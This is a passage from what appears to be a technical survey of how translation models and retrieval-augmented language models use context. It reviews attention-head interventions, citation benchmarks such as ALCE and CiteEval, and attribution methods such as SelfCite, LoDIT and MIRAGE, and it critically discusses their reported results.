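Perturbing the whole context doesn't show which words the model used. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) took a more precise approach, changing one attention head at a time. They later extended this method to language models and more kinds of context dependence.

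For each head, they chose a pair of words, such as a German pronoun and its German antecedent, and set the attention from one to the other to a fixed value $C$. If accuracy on ContraPro falls when $C$ is 0.01, the model was relying on that connection. If it rises when $C$ is 0.99, the head could have helped but didn't attend strongly enough. Attention weights come from raw scores $H_{ij}$, so for a single attended word $j$ this requires replacing its score with

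$$\tilde{H}_{ij} = \log\left(\frac{C}{1 - C}\sum_{k \neq j} e^{H_{ik}}\right)$$

The other words keep their scores and share the remaining attention in the same proportions as before.

They applied this to small English–German OpusMT models, which chose the right pronoun 78% of the time with one sentence of context and 79% with three. Most heads paid little attention to any of the connections. Several attended strongly from the German pronoun to the English one, but changing most of these heads had no effect on accuracy. One encoder head didn't attend from the English pronoun to its antecedent, and forcing it to do so improved accuracy by up to 2 percentage points.

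The largest effect came from a decoder head that connected the German pronoun to its German antecedent. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when Mąka and colleagues suppressed that connection, and rose by more than 5 when they strengthened it. These changes are much better evidence that a model used the right cue than a high attention weight would be. The result also agrees with the finding that models use target context more than source context. Mąka and colleagues made some of the improvement permanent by training selected heads to attend more strongly, with gains of up to 5 points.

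The experiment has two limitations. About a fifth of ContraPro's antecedents are in the same sentence as the pronoun, so not all of the effect involves document context. The models also received human translations of the earlier sentences, in which the antecedent is always translated correctly.

### What large language models do with context

The models described so far are small by current standards, and most were trained on a few hundred thousand sentences in which context rarely mattered. Large language models are trained on long documents, so the regulariser explanation doesn't apply to them. They don't need to be trained with an extra context encoder, and they are given the context only when someone uses them.

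The studies described in a 2025 survey by Appicharla and colleagues disagree on how strongly translation models respond to the wrong context. Bawden and Yvon gave the Bloom models either the previous line of a dialogue or a random example before each translation, and the previous line worked only very slightly better. Sia and Duh gave GPT-Neo, Bloom and XGLM five examples and found that the five previous sentences worked best, followed by random sentences from the same document and then random sentences from elsewhere. The order of the examples made no difference. This suggests that the models relied more on the document's vocabulary and style than on its argument. The examples in both studies included translations, so they also showed the models how to do the task.

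Cui and colleagues, also in the survey, found that models with 14 to 72 billion parameters handled random examples better than smaller ones did. Larger models may be better at recognising irrelevant text, or they may make less use of any examples, and overall quality scores can't distinguish the two. The average score again hid the effect of context in the same study, where models prompted without examples came close to the best method on overall quality but did poorly at supplying pronouns that the source language leaves out.

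The clearest evidence that language models use target context comes from DiscEvalMT, where the right pronoun depends on the French translation of the first sentence. When Ataee and colleagues gave GPT-4o that translation but no instruction to reason, it got 84% of the pronoun items right in one half of the suite and 90% in the other, compared with a 50% baseline. The test doesn't show which French words the model relied on, because both the noun and an article such as *la* indicate the gender.

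Prompting a model with a whole document gives it much more context, but also changes the task. In the survey's account of work by Karpinska and Iyyer, readers preferred GPT-3.5's translations of literary paragraphs when it translated whole paragraphs rather than individual sentences. With long documents, however, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 left out parts of the text when translating everything in one response. The models did better when they translated the document piece by piece in a single conversation, with their earlier translations still in view. They did better again when they could read the whole source document first, which suggests that context in both languages helps.

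A model that uses its earlier translations as context can repeat its own mistakes. According to the survey, Wu and colleagues (2024) saw this in smaller models that they had trained for document translation. Errors spread through the document and led to poor translations.

These studies show that language models often translate better with a document than without it, but they don't explain why. A paragraph may read better because the model resolved its pronouns correctly, or because it was free to join sentences and vary their rhythm. A perturbation test that scores pronouns, ellipsis and politeness separately would help distinguish these explanations, particularly for models released since 2025.

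### Three meanings of "uses context"

A claim that a model uses context may mean that context improves its translations. In older encoder-decoder models, the gains in average quality mostly didn't come from context, since better regularisation achieved as much. Context did improve pronoun translation in the models that learned to use it. Language models seem to translate better overall with context, unless the document is so long that they start leaving things out.

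The claim that a model uses context may also mean that its output changes when the context changes. The output of concatenation models changes readily, whereas that of some multi-encoder models hardly changes. A model must be sensitive to context to use it, but sensitivity doesn't show that the model uses context sensibly, because nonsensical context can also disrupt a translation.

In the strictest sense, a model uses context only if it relies on the words that resolve the ambiguity. Mąka and colleagues' decoder head meets this standard for German pronouns, and Voita and colleagues' attention results suggest the same for Russian. There is much less evidence for other phenomena or for large language models. For the latter, high accuracy on DiscEvalMT shows that the context mattered, but not which words in it the model relied on.

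Attribution is supposed to identify that cue, but it needs a model that is sensitive to context. With its default threshold, PECoRe would probably report context-sensitive words and cues even for the multi-encoder model whose translations scored the same with random context. A perturbation test is therefore worth running before interpreting the attributions.

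## How models write their own citations

A translation doesn't show which parts of the context the model relied on, so researchers have to infer this with attribution methods. In RAG, the model can cite its sources itself. If the passages in the prompt are numbered, the model can write a passage's number after a sentence, predicting it like any other token. Such a self-citation isn't necessarily a record of where the sentence came from, because the model usually picks the source after it has already made the claim.

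### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

The simplest way to get self-citations is few-shot prompting, or putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used it to test models on ALCE, their benchmark for citations. Each prompt contained an instruction to cite, two sample answers with citations, and usually the top five 100-word passages from a search. ALCE has 1,000 questions each from the datasets ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions whose answer is a list) and ELI5 ("how" and "why" questions from Reddit). On ASQA, the cited passages fully supported about 74% of ChatGPT's sentences, but only 11% of those by LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions. On ELI5, about half of the sentences by ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support.

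Models can learn to cite through fine-tuning. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) teaches a model to select supporting quotes first and then write an answer guided by them. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) trains the model with rewards instead. Both use ALCE's scores to evaluate the citations.

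A system can also write the answer first and add citations afterwards. In an extreme version by Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT answered without seeing any passages, and a search program then attached the best match to each sentence. The answers contained almost as many of the expected facts as before (38% against 40% on ASQA), but the attached passages supported only 27% of the sentences. Even the citations that do support their sentences can't be faithful, because ChatGPT never saw the passages.

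Citing afterwards can work much better than that. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems of each kind, nearly all built on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results the paper highlights for each dataset. Coverage is the share of reference citations that appear in the response, and correctness is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall.

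| Dataset | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Two human annotators also preferred the systems that cited afterwards. The evidence supported every claim in 78% of those systems' responses, compared with 69% for the systems that cited while writing. Citations that were invented or pointed outside the reference collection appeared in 37% of responses from systems that cited afterwards and 41% from those that cited while writing.

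Saxena and colleagues recommend citing after writing in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, and citing while writing where precision matters most. But their systems differ in more than timing. The most advanced system that cites after writing searches repeatedly and checks its citations, whereas the most advanced one that cites while writing reasons step by step. On FEVER, retrieval alone raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%, a much larger change than any correctness difference in the table. The recommendation also concerns how well the evidence supports the text, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know where the answer came from.

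### How ALCE scores a citation

ALCE measures citation recall with TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. Each sentence scores 1 if its cited passages, joined together, imply it, and 0 if they don't or if it has no citation.

Each citation gets a precision score of 0 or 1. The score is 0 if the citation's sentence has a recall of 0 or if the cited passage is irrelevant, meaning that it doesn't imply the sentence by itself and the other cited passages still imply the sentence without it. Otherwise, the score is 1.

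Suppose passage A says, "The United States declared independence in July 1776," and passage B says, "The war ended with a treaty in September 1783." A model writes two sentences:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States declared independence in 1776. | A and B | 1 | 1 for A, 0 for B |
| The war ended in 1783. | A | 0 | 0 for A |

The answer's citation recall is 1/2. Its citation precision is 1/3 because only one of its three citations counts as precise. The harmonic mean of the two, the citation F1, is 0.40. If the first sentence had given both dates, it would have needed both passages, and both citations would have counted as precise.

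An entailment model can check whether a passage implies a sentence, and Gao and colleagues found that their scores correlated strongly with human judgements. But the model, TRUE, outputs only yes or no. If a sentence combines the date of independence with a fact that no passage contains, citing A scores 0 on both measures, even though a reader could use A to verify the date.

*ALiiCE* (2024) points out that when one cited passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only part of it, ALCE marks the second as redundant, although citing it is reasonable. ALiiCE splits each sentence into separate claims and scores those instead. It also notes that several long passages together may exceed the entailment model's input limit.

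Entailment also can't show whether the model used the passage, so the citation to A would get the same score if the date came from memory. It also doesn't show that a passage is reliable or that the answer is useful. A system that copies the first search result and cites it gets nearly perfect citation scores. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness, which exposes such systems.

Gao and colleagues also used the score to choose between answers. They generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, which raised recall on ASQA from 73.6% to 84.8%. Some increase was inevitable because they used the same score to select the answers and to evaluate them, but their human evaluation also found an improvement.

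### Judging citations against the alternatives

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that citations should be judged on more than whether the source supports the statement. For example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script for inertia. The script supports the statement, so an entailment model accepts the citation, but a physics book would be a better source. CiteEval therefore evaluates citations using all the retrieved passages, including those the model didn't cite, along with the question and the rest of the answer.

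The evaluation procedure first removes statements that need no citation, such as a sentence that repeats the question or a conclusion drawn from earlier sentences. For each remaining statement, the evaluator lists the edits that would improve the citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding missing evidence, and then rates the citations from 1 to 5. Human annotators followed this procedure for 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. They gave the top score to 62% of the statements they rated and the lowest score to 10%.

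Xu and colleagues then compared automatic scores with the human ratings.

| Automatic score | Model used as judge | Correlation for statements | Correlation for whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE-style recall | TRUE | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| AttriScore, which judges each citation alone | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| LQAC recall, a later entailment-based score | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CiteEval's automatic version | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.67 |

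A stronger judge isn't enough by itself, since AttriScore did little better than ALCE's measure. LQAC closed more than half of the gap without CiteEval's extra steps. CiteEval also had an advantage, because the annotators followed the same guidelines its automatic version implements.

Counting missing citations can change how good a system looks. LongCite-8B, a model fine-tuned to cite, scored 0.85 on the statements it cited but 0.56 when uncited statements counted against it. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 0.95 to 0.90. Across the models, longer answers tended to contain more uncited statements.

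CiteEval doesn't test faithfulness either. Its annotators labeled statements as coming from parametric memory when the facts appeared nowhere in the passages, question or earlier answer, which was the case for 3% of the annotated statements. If a model draws a fact from parametric memory and a passage also contains it, CiteEval attributes the statement to the passage.

### Training citations with a removal test

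*SelfCite* (2025), by Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, trains models to cite without human labels. After each statement, the model cites sentences from the context by number. The reward comes from running the model again with parts of the context removed. It is higher when removing the cited sentences makes the statement less probable, which suggests they are necessary, and when keeping only those sentences preserves the statement's probability, which suggests they are sufficient.

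Let $r$ be the statement, $C$ the context and $E$ the cited sentences. Leaving out the question and earlier text, which stay the same, the two parts of the reward add up to

$$\log\frac{P(r \mid C)}{P(r \mid C \setminus E)} + \log\frac{P(r \mid E)}{P(r \mid C)} = \log\frac{P(r \mid E)}{P(r \mid C \setminus E)}$$

Suppose the statement has a probability of 0.80 with the full context, 0.10 without the cited sentences and 0.75 with only those sentences. The first part is log 8, or 2.08, and the second is −0.06, for a total reward of 2.01.

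The second part helps when passages repeat each other, as in the leave-one-out example where passages A and B both stated the answer and each scored close to zero. Under this reward, citing A alone scores 0, while citing an irrelevant third passage scores log(0.10/0.92), or −2.22. Citing both A and B scores +2.22, so the model scores higher by citing every copy of a fact. Citing the entire context would score the same here, so the reward needs some limit on how much the model cites.

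There are two ways to use the reward. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes several candidate citations for a statement and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. In preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of citations to favour the one with the higher reward, and afterwards it can cite without extra runs. The reward is a contributive attribution, much like ContextCite's scores. But after preference optimisation, the system does not check a new citation against the effect of removing its source, so the citation is faithful only if what the model learned carries over to the new answer.

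### Reading citations from logits

*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) presents LoDIT, a method that attributes answers using the model's logits instead of having the model write citations. Each document in the prompt has a short label, such as "AA" or "BB", before and after its text. Whenever the model predicts a word of its answer, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, including the labels. LoDIT uses the labels' logits at each step as scores for the documents.

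To turn these into a citation, LoDIT counts how many tokens in a sentence gave document $k$ a high score. If $\ell_{j}^{k}$ is the logit of that document's label at token $j$, and the sentence has $n$ tokens, it cites the document when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\ell_{j}^{k} > 3\big] > 0.75$$

The label's logit has to exceed 3 for more than three quarters of the tokens. In a 20-token sentence, that means at least 16 tokens.

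An ordinary model's label logits partly reflect how common each label was in the training data and where its document appears in the prompt. Albarede and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 20,312 examples, training it both to answer questions and to match a target logit for each label. The target was 4 for a document that the reference answer cites, 2 for any other document in the prompt, and −2 for a label that isn't in the prompt. Without this training, LoDIT's overall score fell by 22% to 47%.

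The next table compares LoDIT with MIRAGE, which computes citations from the model's internals, and with a model that was trained on data from the Trust-Align benchmark and writes its own citations. All three use Llama 3.1 8B. The overall score averages citation support, answer accuracy and the ability to refuse when the documents don't contain an answer.

| Measure | Method | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
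|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | MIRAGE | 59.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Overall | Written citations, after training | 67.8 | 43.5 | 44.2 |
| Overall | LoDIT | 70.9 | 47.6 | 48.9 |
| Citation support | MIRAGE | 52.9 | 23.7 | 39.5 |
| Citation support | Written citations, after training | 84.5 | 51.1 | 39.9 |
| Citation support | LoDIT | 82.7 | 41.9 | 53.3 |

LoDIT had the best overall score on all three datasets, but the citations that models wrote themselves had better support on two of them. MIRAGE's lower scores are less surprising, because it was not trained on reference citations.

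Albarede and colleagues describe LoDIT's scores as capturing each document's causal influence on the answer, but their evaluation doesn't establish this. The citation measure tests whether a document is in the prompt and supports the sentence, not whether the answer depended on it. The logits were also trained on reference citations, so a high value may only mean that an annotator would have cited the document. A direct test would be to remove the highest-scoring document and check whether the answer's probability falls.

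SelfCite and LoDIT make it harder to separate self-citations from attribution-based ones. SelfCite trains a model to write citations that score well on a removal test, while LoDIT computes its citations from logits that were trained to imitate written ones. How a system produces its citations therefore does not reliably indicate whether they are faithful.

### What happens inside a model when it cites

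In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined what leads Llama 3.1 8B to cite a document when it answers short factual questions from the PopQA dataset. They ran each question twice, each time with a document and instructions to cite it only if it was relevant. In one run, the document contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, it was a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. The prompts were otherwise identical.

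They then used activation patching, which copies an internal representation from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. The output of interest was the choice right after the answer, where the model either opens a bracket to start a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. If $d$ is the logit of the bracket minus that of the full stop, the effect of a patch is

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{distractor}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{distractor}}}$$

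Suppose $d$ is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the distractor. A patch that raises the second value to 1 scores 3/6, or 0.5, because it restores half of the tendency to cite.

The process began in the first feed-forward layer, which changed the representation of "Uganda" in the document. This information then reached "Uganda" in the question. Patching the representation of "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or stop the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. That representation seems to carry a signal that the document mentions the same entity.

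Layers 10 to 20 were central to citing, with many attention heads and feed-forward layers each making a modest contribution. Replacing the output of one head in layer 15 with its output from the distractor run removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite. But copying a single component's output in the other direction, into the distractor run, usually restored only 10–30%. Citing therefore seems to require several signals at once. In the later layers, these signals combined at the end of the answer, where a few components made the opening bracket more likely than the full stop.

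In a second set of experiments, van Dort and Heuss tried to repair mistakes by making the outputs of these components stronger or weaker:

- When the model had left out a citation, strengthening the components by 20% restored it in more than 90% of cases, with almost no effect on the answers.
- When the model had cited an irrelevant document, reducing the components to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 spurious citations. Answers became slightly less accurate.
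- On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, which come with several documents, strengthening the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.001 to 0.024.

The last result is a more than twentyfold improvement, but about 98% of the answers still failed the test. The strict measure may miss some successes, such as answers with "from Document 1" instead of a bracket. The components also don't distinguish good citations from bad ones very well. Across all of PopQA, strengthening them produced more correct citations when the document was relevant, but also slightly more spurious ones when it wasn't.

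van Dort and Heuss conclude that citations rely heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and may come from a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. Part of their evidence is that the representation of the answer itself wasn't among the most decisive influences on whether the model cited. They acknowledge that they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

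The experiment also can't separate name matching from checking whether the document answers the question, because the distractor differs in both its entity and its fact. Even a model that had read the document properly would have to notice that it was about Uganda. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would separate name matching from checking for an answer. The detailed findings also cover only one model and short factual questions with a single document, so longer answers and larger models may work differently.

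### Author labels

If cues other than content affect citations, changing those cues should change which document the model cites. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by telling models whether a human or a language model had written each document. The test used 500 questions from each of two datasets, chosen so that exactly one retrieved document contained the answer to each question.

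In the cleanest version of the experiment, humans had written all the documents and only the labels changed. The relevant document was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written, or the reverse. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| Model | Citation precision, relevant document labelled human | Citation precision, relevant document labelled machine | Answers correct, labelled human | Answers correct, labelled machine |
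|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% | 44.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% | 45.7% | 80.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 65.8% | 78.4% | 79.4% |

All three models cited more accurately when the relevant document was labeled as human-written. The same bias appeared when a language model had rewritten all the documents. The label doesn't indicate which document answers the question, though preferring human authors may be reasonable when sources disagree.

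The answers changed much less than the citations, which is consistent with the suggestion that answering and citing are partly separate. However, the measure of correctness is coarse, because it only checks whether the expected answer appears in the text. Abolghasemi and colleagues warn that people could exploit the bias by adding authorship information to their documents to get more citations. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

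### How much text to cite

Short citations are easier to check, so many systems ask models to cite individual sentences. But a sentence may not make sense by itself. In an example from *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly answered a question about Alberic III but cited only the sentence that named him. The relationship needed to answer the question was in the sentences that followed. When those sentences formed a single unit, the citation supported the answer.

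The experiments used four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters and long documents divided into units of 1 to 32 sentences. The models always received the whole document, so only the size of the units they could cite changed. Larger units contain more text and are therefore more likely to support a statement, so the comparison grouped statements by the total number of sentences they cited. The table shows citation F1 for Llama 3.3 70B.

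| Total sentences cited | Small units | F1 | Best unit size | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 sentence | 0.51 | 2 sentences | 0.59 |
| 4–7 | 1 sentence | 0.51 | 4 sentences | 0.69 |
| 8–15 | 1 sentence | 0.37 | 8 sentences | 0.67 |
| 16–31 | 2 sentences | 0.40 | 4 sentences | 0.68 |
| 32–63 | 4 sentences | 0.50 | 32 sentences | 0.69 |

Units of four to eight sentences gave the best results in about three quarters of the comparisons across the four models. The best size also depended on the task. For statements that cited 16–31 sentences, Llama 3.3 70B did best with 4-sentence units on HotpotQA but with 16-sentence units when summarising government reports.

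Wang and colleagues conclude that sentence-level citation disrupts how models combine information, but they acknowledge that part of the effect comes from the scoring. A unit counts as precise if any of it is relevant, so one relevant sentence makes an eight-sentence unit precise. If a model cites the same eight sentences separately, the other seven count as errors.

Controlling for the total amount of text doesn't remove this problem. In every row of the table except the fourth, the best result comes from statements with exactly one citation. In the third row, for example, the comparison is between statements that cite one eight-sentence block and statements that cite about ten separate sentences. The second group may also contain harder claims, since the model decided how much to cite.

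Recall is better evidence because it measures whether all the cited text together supports the statement. When the 120-billion-parameter model cited 16–31 sentences, recall was highest with eight-sentence units and fell with sixteen-sentence units. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in 94% of the cases they examined. This supports using paragraph-sized citations, at least in long documents. Changing from single sentences to the unit size with the best citation F1 had little effect on answer correctness, with differences between −2.3% and +4.4% across the four models. But someone checking a paragraph-sized citation has to find the relevant sentence within it.

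## Building citations from a model's internal computation

Attribution methods can add citations to an answer without the model having to write them. MIRAGE, which Qi and colleagues adapted from PECoRe, traces individual answer tokens to the retrieved passages and combines the results into one citation for each sentence.

### From tokens to a citation

MIRAGE's first step flags the context-sensitive answer tokens, and its second scores every passage token for its influence on each of them. For each flagged token, MIRAGE keeps only the highest-scoring passage tokens, either the top 3 or the top 5%, and looks up which passages contain them. The sentence cites every passage found in this way:

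$$\mathrm{citations}(y) = \bigcup_{y_i \in T(y)} \{\mathrm{doc}(c_j) : c_j \in K(y_i)\}$$

Here $T(y)$ is the set of flagged tokens in sentence $y$, $K(y_i)$ is the set of passage tokens kept for flagged token $y_i$, and $\mathrm{doc}(c_j)$ is the passage that contains token $c_j$.

Suppose a model answers a question about the Sydney Harbour Bridge from three passages. Passage 1 gives the year it opened, 1932. Passage 2 gives the length of its main span, 503 metres. Passage 3 is about climbing tours of the bridge, which opened in 1998. The model writes, "The bridge opened in 1932 and has a main span of 503 metres," and MIRAGE flags "1932" and "503". With invented scores, the second step might look like this:

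| Flagged token | Highest-scoring passage tokens | Passages from top 3 | Passages from top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | "1932" in passage 1 (0.90), "opened" in passage 1 (0.30), "opened" in passage 3 (0.12) | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 503 | "503" in passage 2 (0.80), "metres" in passage 2 (0.78), "span" in passage 2 (0.25) | 2 | 2 |

The top 3 rule cites all three passages. ALCE would count the citation to the tours passage as irrelevant, so precision would be 2/3. The top 5% rule cites only passages 1 and 2, for a precision of 1. The calculation takes two forward passes and two backward passes, one for each flagged token.

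In the example, "top 5%" means scores in the top 5% of the range between the lowest and highest scores, so the cut-off for "1932" is about 0.86. Qi and colleagues' formula could also mean the top 5% of tokens, but their results fit the first reading better. Five passages of 100 words contain at least 500 tokens, so 5% would be at least 25 tokens. Selecting that many would mean citing every passage that the top 3 rule cites, and usually others, which should lower precision. But in their tests on long answers, the top 5% rule had higher precision than the top 3 rule for both models.

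Because MIRAGE takes a union, a single token is enough to add a passage to the citation. In one answer about overbooked flights, the model wrote "According to a report from Science ABC", and MIRAGE cited two passages because both had that name in their titles. Only one of them supported the claim that followed. In another answer, MIRAGE traced the word "Document" to the label of an irrelevant passage. These passages probably made the words more likely, but a reader would expect a citation to support the claim. Requiring several influential tokens would remove such citations, but it could also remove passage 2 from the bridge example, where the claim depends on one number.

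### Agreement with human labels

Qi and colleagues first compared MIRAGE with human judgements on XOR-AttriQA, a dataset of short factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. CORA, a multilingual RAG model, had written a one-sentence answer to each question, and annotators had judged whether each retrieved passage supported the answer.

Gradients describe how a model computes an output from a particular prompt, so they can explain an answer only if the model produces it from that prompt. XOR-AttriQA doesn't preserve the original order of the passages, so Qi and colleagues shuffled them up to 200 times for each question until CORA produced exactly the annotated answer. They dropped the question if it never did. This left 142 of 500 examples for calibration and 1,144 of 4,720 for testing. The remaining questions may be easier than average, since CORA could reproduce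 their answers without the original prompt.

The table shows how often each method agreed with the annotators. The entailment model is TRUE, which was trained mainly on English data. MIRAGE uses the top 5% rule and flags tokens either with a threshold calibrated on the 142 labelled examples or with the sentence-by-sentence rule.

| Method | Bengali | Finnish | Japanese | Russian | Telugu | Average |
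|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 33.8% | 83.7% | 86.5% | 85.8% | 50.0% | 68.0% |
| Entailment model after machine translation into English | 82.6% | 83.7% | 90.5% | 81.7% | 82.5% | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated | 81.7% | 80.1% | 89.2% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 83.4% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated | 84.4% | 83.0% | 91.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% | 86.7% |

MIRAGE's advantage over the entailment model comes almost entirely from Bengali and Telugu. Translation removes most of that advantage but requires a translation system as well as the entailment model. MIRAGE needs neither, because CORA already handles all five languages.

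On the full dataset, Qi and colleagues used forced decoding to make CORA score the annotated answers, with one passage at a time. MIRAGE averaged 86.9% with calibration and 82.7% without. A large entailment model trained on a million examples reached 92.2%, and Google's PaLM 2, fine-tuned on 250 labelled examples, reached 94.1%. Qi and colleagues describe MIRAGE's results as in line with the other methods, which is generous given a gap of at least five points. A model trained to recognise support should do better here, because the annotators marked support. This version of the test used only MIRAGE's first step, so it didn't test whether the method could find the right passage among several.

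### Longer answers

The second experiment used ELI5, whose questions need answers of several sentences. Zephyr and LLaMA 2, each with 7 billion parameters, were instructed to answer from five passages and cite them. Qi and colleagues then deleted the citations and had MIRAGE add its own to the same text, so differences in the answers couldn't affect the comparison. Because ELI5 has no human citation labels, they used the uncalibrated version of MIRAGE and scored the citations with TRUE. They averaged the results over three runs.

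| Model | Citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Written by the model | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE, top 3 | 38.3 | 46.2 | 41.9 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | Written by the model | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE, top 3 | 21.8 | 29.6 | 25.1 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE's largest gains are in recall, mainly because the models often failed to cite anything. Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation, and LLaMA 2 left 62.4%. At least one sentence lacked a citation in 95.7% of Zephyr's answers and 99.3% of LLaMA 2's. Since uncited sentences count as 0, the models' own recall could reach at most about 45% for Zephyr and 38% for LLaMA 2. Their actual recall was about half that, so about half of the sentences they did cite had full support.

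With LLaMA 2, MIRAGE raised recall by 9 points but lowered precision by nearly 12, so F1 hardly improved. With Zephyr, the top 5% rule improved both recall and precision. MIRAGE and self-citation both did worse in short sentences, and MIRAGE did better than self-citation except in sentences of ten tokens or fewer.

An advantage of MIRAGE is that the prompt doesn't have to ask for citations. When Qi and colleagues left out the instructions to cite, Zephyr's answers became more fluent and slightly more accurate, but MIRAGE's F1 fell from 45.6 to 34.1 for Zephyr and from 27.6 to 20.6 for LLaMA 2. Qi and colleagues suggest that models stay closer to the passages when the prompt asks for citations. If so, instructions to cite can be useful even when a system discards the model's own citations.

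These scores, like the others that *Cited but Unused* (2026) reviews, measure support and not faithfulness.

### The library alarm

Two disagreements between the methods come from one ELI5 question about how a bar code sets off a library's alarm. In one, Zephyr wrote that librarians "desensitize" a book at checkout and "sensitize" it on return. One retrieved passage described exactly this, but Zephyr cited nothing. MIRAGE cited the passage for both sentences, and TRUE gave the same result.

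In the second, Zephyr wrote, "False alarms can be prevented by entering the code on the keypad." It cited a passage explaining that entering a code stops a security system's siren after someone has set it off by accident. TRUE accepted this citation, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues judge MIRAGE correct because stopping an alarm isn't the same as preventing one. In another run, Zephyr wrote that a person could "cancel" the alarm at the keypad, and MIRAGE cited the passage.

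They are right that the passage doesn't support the first version of the claim, but it could still have influenced it. A model is unlikely to mention a keypad from a question about library bar codes alone, so the code and the keypad probably came from the passage. If so, Zephyr used the passage but got it wrong, and a contributive method should return it as a source. MIRAGE flags only tokens that stand out from the rest of the answer, which may be why it missed the passage. Removing the passage and scoring the sentence again would better test whether the passage influenced it.

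### Limits of the first results

The ELI5 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Both models date from 2023, and their developers had not trained them to cite. Qi and colleagues mention Cohere's Command R models as early examples of models trained to do so. They also tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Newer models leave out fewer citations, so the gain in recall would probably be smaller today.

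MIRAGE also needs access to a model's weights, which most commercial services don't provide. Qi and colleagues suggest having a smaller model score the answer by forced decoding and taking the citations from that model. But they warn in the same paper that forcing a model to score an answer it wouldn't have written is likely to make the attribution less valid.

The second step can use any attribution method, and the ELI5 results cover only one. Gradients were also slow in a later test by Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, gradients took almost 22 seconds per sentence on ASQA and needed three graphics cards, while a method based on attention weights took 0.12 seconds on one card.

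### Matching hidden states

Another way to find the source of an answer is to compare the model's representations of the answer and the passages. In *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024) noticed that answers often consist of phrases copied from the context, joined by the model's own words. They proposed that a model's hidden states, the numerical representations of each token inside its layers, contain information about where the copied phrases came from.

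Their method runs the document, question and answer through the model once. For a phrase $S$ of $n$ tokens, it averages the hidden states $h_i$ from one layer:

$$h_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} h_i$$

It finds the document tokens with the most similar hidden states, measured by cosine similarity, and uses them as anchors. It then averages the hidden states in windows of text around each anchor and returns the window most similar to $h_S$. Comparing hidden states can distinguish identical words in different contexts. In the bridge example, a search for the string "1932" could also match an engineer's birth year, but the hidden state of "1932" reflects the words before it.

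Phukan and colleagues tested how often the method found the right source for a copied phrase in two datasets, QuoteSum and Veri-gran. QuoteSum contains answers that people wrote by combining quotations, with an average of 3.4 passages per question. Veri-gran contains answers from commercial search engines, with an average of 69 passages per question.

| Method | QuoteSum | Veri-gran |
|---|---|---|
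| Hidden states, Llama 7B | 87.5% | 77.3% |
| Hidden states, Mistral 7B | 90.0% | 77.7% |
| Hidden states, Yi 6B | 89.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4, asked for the source | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| BM25, a keyword search | 75.7% | 68.2% |
| People | not reported | 92.0% |

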